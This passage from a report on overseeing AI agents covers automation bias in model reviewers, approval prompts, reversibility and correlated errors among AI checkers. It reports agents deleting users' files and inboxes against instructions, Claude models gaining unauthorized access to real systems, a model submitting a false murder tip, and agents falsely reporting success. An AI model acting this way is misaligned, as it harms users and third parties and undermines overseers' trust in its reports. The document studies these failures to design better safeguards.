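The models' written answers suggest why. After a warning that a check is missing, a model usually goes to that line, finds the check and dismisses the warning. After an assurance that the check exists, it often just repeats the claim. The model deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false warnings but only 28% of the false assurances. When the researchers asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false warnings and 76% of the false assurances. It could usually find the mistake but had not looked for it, which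 resembles weak automation bias in people. Some of the gap may remain because confirming that a check is absent is harder than finding one that is there.

### Which remedies helped the models

Liu and Gao presented the same notes in several ways. The table shows how each presentation changed the share of flaws that deepseek-chat found when the notes falsely claimed the code was safe.

| Remedy | Change in flaws found |
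|---|---|
| Tell the model to quote the code before relying on a note | +11 points, not significant |
| Reword assurances as claims to verify | +18 points at first, but +8 and not significant on new code |
| Print the line of code that each note cites | No effect |
| Have the model judge the code before it sees the notes | +5 points, not significant |
| Check each note in a separate request and remove those refuted | +6 points, not significant |
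| Check each note in a separate request and list those refuted | +12 points on new code |

Printing the line that a note cited had no effect, even when the line contradicted the note. People in the life-support experiments made a similar mistake when they opened the right readings but didn't take them in. Judging before seeing the note, a form of cognitive forcing, did little to counter false notes, but it was the only remedy that made the tool's true notes measurably useful.

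The separate check worked best for deepseek-chat, in a test whose hypothesis the researchers had fixed beforehand. For qwen-plus, the gain was only 6 points and could be due to chance. The check roughly doubles the number of requests. Because it used the same model, it can correct the model's failure to look, but probably not its lack of understanding.

Other experiments had similar results. Liu and Gao cite ClashEval, in which models abandoned their own correct answer more than 60% of the time in favor of incorrect text they had retrieved. They also cite work by Shahriar and colleagues, in which a "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE" label from an earlier automated analysis influenced all eight models.

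These experiments stop at a verdict, before any action is taken, and the main one used invented notes about isolated functions. If the pattern extends to agents, the riskiest messages are reassuring ones such as "backup complete" or "nothing uses this file". An agent that accepts such a message no longer has a reason to pause, and may then delete the only copy.

### When the wrong label is "simulation"

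A model can also be wrong about where it is acting. In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

The models disregarded or misread evidence that their surroundings were real, some more than others. When the researchers showed separate copies of one model the same outputs without the earlier history, the copies were much more likely to recognize signs of a real system. So the evidence was readable, but the model gave it less weight while pursuing the task.

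This error matters for confirmation because actions in a simulation cause no lasting harm, so an agent that treats its surroundings as simulated has no reason to ask before irreversible steps in particular.

### What agents have deleted and submitted

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection of cases. They analyzed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that damaged or leaked files or had flaws that would let them do so. Agents erased whole drives and personal documents. One tried to delete a file named "~" and instead deleted the user's home directory, because "~" is also shorthand for that directory.

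In the reports that recorded whether the user could recover, 40% of cases involved permanent loss, including 23% in which everything affected was lost. Another 29% took substantial effort to repair. In the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases and gave a false account in 11%. An agent's claim that a task went well is therefore weak evidence that it did. People are more likely to post about a disaster than about a file they restored in a minute, so these percentages describe the reported cases, not the usual outcome of a mistake.

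Telling an agent to ask first does not always prevent harm. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Zhong and colleagues found 56 reports in which an agent failed to follow an explicit instruction. In 28 of them, the session had grown so long that the instruction was no longer in the agent's working text.

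Some unwanted actions affect people who have nothing to do with the agent. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had asked it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page. Its instructions barred it from logging in, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

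The police system marked the tip as spam, and it never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7. If a detective had received it in July, they would have had more than two months to question someone because of it, and deleting the tip afterwards could not have undone the questioning.

In another Anthropic evaluation, the same model had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form. It submitted several forms anyway because it expected another confirmation page, which did not exist, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Staff at US Central Command made a similar mistake when they went ahead because they expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, a check that did not exist.

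Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, reports that Anthropic attributes most of the behavior in its October report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot finish a task. The police tip fits that description poorly because there was no restriction to work around. Nobody had thought to forbid this harmful action in the instructions.

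### Models ask less often when they act

Experiments can measure how often agents ask when they should, which incident reports cannot. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models 156 short scenarios about files, messages, purchases and similar tasks. Each model could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Some scenarios came in pairs that differed mainly in whether the action could be undone. For example, a user asks the agent to clean up generated files, which means either moving a picture to the trash, where it stays for 30 days, or deleting it permanently.

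Making the action irreversible reduced how often the models chose to act by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. Each feature had only 12 pairs, and some of the pairs also differed in other ways.

Pochampally then gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. Every model asked less often than it had when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgments but asked in only 4.2% of the tasks, and Gemini 3.6 Flash fell from 40.0% to 6.7%. The cause is unclear because, among other differences, the models had to work out the action themselves in the tasks, and nobody mentioned permission. But a company that tests its agent only by asking "should you do this?" may greatly overestimate how often the agent will stop to ask.

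Models did much better with written rules. Pochampally tested three models on cases where a stated policy determined whether to act or ask, and they scored between 97.3% and 100%. These tests were short, whereas many of the failures in Zhong and colleagues' collection came from long sessions in which the rule was no longer in view. A clear rule probably helps most when the software repeats it just before the model acts, or enforces it without relying on the model.

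Models also fail to pause when an instruction is probably a mistake. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a test in which the request jumped from archiving a few items to removing everything, and Gemini 3 Flash carried out the irreversible mass deletion and reported it as a success. In another test, a $5 million transfer failed only because the simulated account did not hold enough money.

### What a 97% approval rate proves

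The usual safeguard is an approval prompt. The software that runs the agent pauses before certain actions, displays the command, and waits for the user to approve or reject it. This pause can stop a mistake before it causes harm, but only if the user can recognize the mistake.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. The company takes such rates as a sign that many people click without reading.

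A high approval rate alone does not show whether reviewers read the requests. If 1 request in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of requests and a reviewer who never reads them approves 100%. The two rates are almost the same, although only the perfect reviewer stops the dangerous requests. Telling the reviewers apart requires planting dangerous requests and counting how many each one rejects.

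Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command during coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

If people approve 98% of safe commands and 86.4% of dangerous ones, an approval provides almost no confirmation that a command is safe. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies the odds that the command is safe by only 1.13 (98 / 86.4).

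The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may read more carefully when their own data is at risk. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, which supports its decision to replace most prompts with the classifier. But a lack of personal stakes doesn't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because the stakes were the same throughout.

People did better in Yan's experiment, in which 113 people without a software background supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action separately blocked roughly 60% of those seven. Another group, who first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, blocked about 40%.

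People could have used the standing rules to settle decisions in advance, but they chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules. In this group, people approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. Yan compared whole designs, so the experiment does not show why this group approved more.

The difference between 60% and 13.6% may be due to how often something was wrong. More than a third of the actions in Yan's experiment were unwanted, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Real use is closer to Anthropic's test, so Yan's figure probably overstates how careful people are.

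Many users can't judge an approval request even if they read it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in products show a raw command on a single line. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a routine command to build a program can also run hidden code that reads the user's SSH key, a secret file used to log in to other computers. A user who approves the command does not show automation bias in the sense used here, because the prompt contains no contrary evidence.

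### How people supervise agents in practice

According to a summary posted by CFA UK, Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as people interrupted it.

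These figures could mean that people learn to supervise by watching for trouble instead of approving each step. The Greek Courier's repost of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), cautions that some of the change may just reflect preference, since the product asks for manual approval by default and users have to learn how to switch it off.

Users who watch an agent work can prevent harm only if it develops slowly enough for them to step in. A user who sees an agent editing the wrong file can stop it and restore the old version, but deleting a database may take less than a second. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with all permission checks switched off.

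In August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for several plans. The classifier checks each potentially risky action against written rules. A vague request does not authorize an irreversible step. For example, if a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", it is not allowed to delete the shared copies, because the user may have meant only the local ones. Users can't override some bans within the mode, such as the one on sending secrets to an outside service. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review actions themselves when an agent makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

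### Making mistakes reversible

A company needs fewer approvals if its agents' mistakes can be undone. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a staging area and leaves the original files untouched until the user accepts them. It also records a snapshot after each command, so the agent can see which files the command changed and restore an earlier snapshot.

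They tested it on 11 tasks in which a command had a hidden destructive side effect. In 8, the agent noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other 3, the changes appeared to fit the task, but they stayed in the staging area, where the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as before, with fewer interruptions for the user.

Staging replaces many small approvals with one larger one, which the user could still accept without reading. But the user reviews the changes after the commands have run, so they can see actual effects instead of a prediction. People may also take larger decisions more seriously. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests, though many of those rejections probably reflect the user's preferences rather than danger.

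Undo works only in systems that keep the old state, so it can't reverse the leak of a password. *Parallax* (2026) proposes taking a snapshot before every destructive step. It acknowledges that snapshots cannot recall an email or reverse an action on someone else's system, and recommends human approval for such actions. Some outside actions can still be delayed. For example, holding outgoing messages for ten minutes gives the sender time to cancel.

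A step can be irreversible even if its technical effects can be undone. One test in *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) requires an agent to get a board's approval before changing a company's computer systems. If the agent makes the change first, someone can restore the old setting, but the agent will still have acted without authorization.

The third approach is to limit what an agent can access. An agent with read-only access cannot delete a database, even if it misjudges a label. After the false police tip and similar cases, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Such limits do not depend on the model's judgment or the user's attention, but they are hard to set correctly. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports in which a sandbox, a restricted area for running commands, did not suit the work. Some sandboxes blocked legitimate tasks so often that users had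 reason to turn them off. An agent could also still destroy any files inside the sandbox.

### How often should an agent ask?

The main objection to asking for approval is that frequent prompts defeat the purpose of having an agent and teach people to approve without reading. The evidence supports both points. Many users turned the prompts off, and Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated.

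The objection is much weaker against a rule that covers only irreversible steps. In Anthropic's February study, 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026). An agent that asked for confirmation only before those actions would ask once every 125 actions on average.

The agent's software would first have to identify irreversible actions. Suppose it flags 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of other actions. If 80 of 10,000 actions were irreversible, it would flag 76 of those and about 99 others. The user would see about 175 confirmation requests instead of 10,000, and more than 40% of them would concern irreversible actions. Four irreversible actions would still go ahead without confirmation, so the agent would also need backups and limited access.

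An agent with better judgment could ask fewer unnecessary questions and also miss fewer necessary ones. In *DelegationBench*, GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 55% of the cases where most of the human judges would have held back, and held back in 19% of the cases where most would have acted. It made both kinds of error, so its problem is not simply too much or too little caution. The judges were only three computer science students, who often disagreed.

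The wording of the approval request matters too. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends that the request restate what the user wanted, identify the exact action, and describe its consequence in a form the user can check. A user has more reason to refuse when asked "Permanently delete 412 photos that have no other copy?" than when shown a line of code. If the agent claims that another copy exists, the user needs a way to verify it. Otherwise, the user may approve the deletion because of the agent's mistake.

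Checking each step separately can also miss harm that builds up over several steps. *The Controllability Trap* (2026) proposes scoring each action a military AI agent takes from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (fully irreversible) and keeping a running total. When the total reached a set limit, the agent would have to stop until a person authorized it to continue. With a limit of 1, for example, an agent would have to stop after five steps scored 0.2 each, even if no single step needed approval.

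## Can a second AI model serve as the independent check?

A second AI model can review every action an agent proposes, within seconds, at little expense and without fatigue. It may also catch more than a person would, as Anthropic's classifier did in the test with planted commands. But a second model provides independent confirmation only if it is usually right when the first model is wrong. Capable models often make the same mistakes, even when different companies built them.

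### How often models share a mistake

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so their overall agreement reveals little about their errors. A better measure is how often they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. If a question has three wrong options, two models that chose among them at random would match a third of the time.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, applied this measure to two public collections of multiple-choice answers.

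| Collection | Models | Questions | Same answer when both were wrong | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Random choice is a low baseline for shared errors, because some wrong options are more plausible than others and even unrelated models might choose them. Using a different company's model may therefore not solve the problem. The immediate danger doesn't depend on why the models make the same error, because a second check fails whenever it repeats the first model's mistake.

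Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a score that adjusts for the models' accuracy and also takes account of the probability they give each answer:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each label 90% of aircraft correctly as friendly or hostile. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 82% of aircraft: 81% that both label correctly and 1% that both mislabel. If they actually agree on 91%, the score is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Both models then mislabel the same 5.5% of aircraft, so the second model misses 55% of the first one's errors, instead of the 10% it would miss if their errors were independent.

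In both studies, more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern even after allowing for shared developers and designs.

Faulty answer keys may explain part of this trend. As models improve, a larger share of their apparent errors may be mistakes in the key, and two accurate models will both be marked wrong on those questions.

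### Do current models still fail together?

A 2026 experiment found strong overlap among newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs with known answers. They measured error correlation, which is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when two models fail on exactly the same cases. They then estimated how many independent judges each panel was worth:

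effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average error correlation)

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| 3 Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| 6 frontier and 5 open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

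GPT, Claude and Grok made joint errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that rate, if each is wrong 8% of the time, a verdict that two of them agree on is wrong about 5% of the time. That is better than one judge's 8%, but far worse than the under 1% expected if their errors were independent.

The mixed panel had the most independent evidence but not the best accuracy, because its weaker members cast many wrong votes. The effective number measures how much information the votes share, so it can't by itself predict which panel will be most accurate.

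Adding more models does little to solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another. The panel scored 72.0%, and its best member scored 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of that quality would almost never agree on a wrong answer. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found 17 of 330 mathematics problems that all 67 models tested got wrong.

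A vote can also discard a correct answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Models from different developers also make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among models from three developers, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

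### Choosing a reviewer that differs

A reviewer that shares a model's mistakes will mark them as correct. Goel and colleagues found that all nine models they used as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the test.

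Choosing a model from another family reduces this bias. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine kinds of task. Reviewers helped most when they checked a different family's answers and least when they checked their own. They accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions more closely resembled their own. Extra training in reasoning made models worse at filtering their own mistakes but better at filtering those of other families.

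The developer's name is only a rough guide to how different two models are. In Chen's tests on a mixture of subjects, the average error correlation was 0.53 between models in the same family and 0.46 between models in different families. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between pairs of frontier models from the same company and pairs from different companies.

How similarly two models write may be a better clue to whether they make the same errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a compression program to compare text from 38 models. Two texts count as similar if one helps the program shorten the other. On separate tests, the least similar pairs of models shared about half as many errors beyond chance as the most similar pairs. The relationship was modest, so an organization would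 do better to run both models on its own cases with known answers and count the errors they share.

### When a second model improves the result

A second model can still improve accuracy considerably, especially in mathematics. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had models from several families solve each problem separately, then used their most common answer to choose among 12 candidate solutions. Compared with taking the first model's own most frequent answer, this raised the number of correct answers from 11 to 17 on a 30-problem competition, and accuracy from 65.4% to 72.6% on 674 olympiad problems. On graduate science questions, accuracy rose only from 33.3% to 35.9%, which could be due to chance.

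Liu's explanation is that wrong answers in mathematics scatter across many values while correct ones coincide, but models share misconceptions about science. The advantage in mathematics disappears when a classifier has only two labels, because two models that are both wrong about whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile must give the same label.

A second model can also find errors in longer work. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. A cheaper model from another company did no better than Claude. Song also could not check Claude's reviews against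 its raw output, so the comparison is less certain.

Second models also raise false alarms. In 136 of Song's cases, a reviewing model wrongly flagged a tool or feature as nonexistent, perhaps because its training data covered different products.

### Hiding the first model's work

An AI reviewer that sees earlier reasoning may repeat it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes an AI that assessed comments on scientific papers. The AI decided that one human reviewer was discussing the wrong paper, then applied the same reasoning to each of that reviewer's later comments, although experts rated the comments correct. Starting a new session for each item would stop an early mistake from affecting later assessments.

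Evidence that a fresh session improves reviews is mixed. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared Claude's reviews using F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of objections that are right. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6%, against 21.7% for a second review in the original session. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which was not significantly worse than a review in a fresh session.

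A blind reviewer can't copy the first answer, but it can still make the same mistake by itself, for example by misreading an image in the same way. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images in *Verification Mirage*. When the models checked their own answers, they accepted 71% of the wrong ones, and they were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors. When they solved the questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, they repeated or effectively repeated the error 79% of the time.

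### A different model or different evidence?

Asking a more specific question can help even if the model stays the same. Jin and colleagues had a model identify a visible feature, such as which side of the body an abnormality is on, that would distinguish its first answer from an alternative. A fresh session then examined that feature without knowing either answer. This check rejected 23.9% of the wrong answers that the models had accepted and 12.1% of the right ones, so it still missed most of the errors.

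*PROVE* (2026) allows a rough comparison between changing the model and changing the check. It scores how well a check separates right from wrong answers about medical images, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Its structured check scored 0.726 when models checked their own answers and 0.821 when a different model checked them. But the self-check still scored higher than every competing method that used GPT-5.4 as a second model. GPT-5.4 scored 0.801 when checking its own answers, so some of the gain from changing models probably came from using a stronger one.

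The wording of a request can lead different models into the same error. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested four models from three developers on statistics that showed a correlation but could not establish its cause. The models avoided claiming a cause in at least 91.7% of trials in an academic setting, but in at most 18.3% when the prompt asked for practical business advice. Asking them to reconsider the causal relationship restored their caution in at least 71.4% of cases. A reviewing model may therefore need a different question from the one the first model answered.

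Asking a second model better questions does not give it information that its input lacks. If a hospital attaches the wrong patient's scan to a record, every model that examines only that scan will describe the wrong patient. Comparing the scan with an earlier one from the right patient, or scanning that patient again, could expose the mistake.

For some tasks, a program can do the check instead of a second model. A short program can test whether a completed Sudoku grid follows the rules, and its result does not depend on a language model's training. Lu and colleagues found larger gains from review on mathematics and logic puzzles than on factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. For factual questions, the reviewer needs a reliable source. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* recommends better models or grounding (tying answers to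 source material) instead of relying on consensus.

### Two models read the same old record

Suppose an AI model reads a database and labels 1,020 sites as military. Of those labels, 950 are correct. Another 50 sites used to be military but are now schools, clinics or homes, and nobody has updated their records. The remaining 20 are civilian sites whose records the model misread.

A second model reads the same database. Even if it caught all 20 misreadings and made no mistakes of its own, which is better than the experiments suggest, it would still approve the 50 sites whose outdated records list them as military.

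In a third check, a model describes the building from a recent satellite image without access to the database label, and the description is then compared with the label. Assume that the model recognizes 80% of the civilian sites and wrongly rejects 4% of the military ones.

| Checks that must agree | Military sites approved | Civilian sites approved |
|---|---|---|
| First model only | 950 | 70 |
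| First model and second reader | 950 | 50 |
| First model and image check | 912 | 14 |
| All three | 912 | 10 |

The image check removes far more errors than a perfect second reader does, even though it misses one civilian site in five. It also holds back 38 military sites, which planners could examine again. The 10 civilian sites that pass all three checks may look military from above, so another model examining the same image might miss many of them. A current public map or a report from someone nearby would be a better next check.

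The result also depends on how planners combine the checks. If they used a majority vote, the two models that read the database would outvote the image check on every outdated record, and planners would approve all 50 sites. Two frozen sensors outvoted the working one in the same way before the A320 crash near Perpignan. To prevent this, a negative result from the image check has to stop the approval, even when both database models return a positive one.
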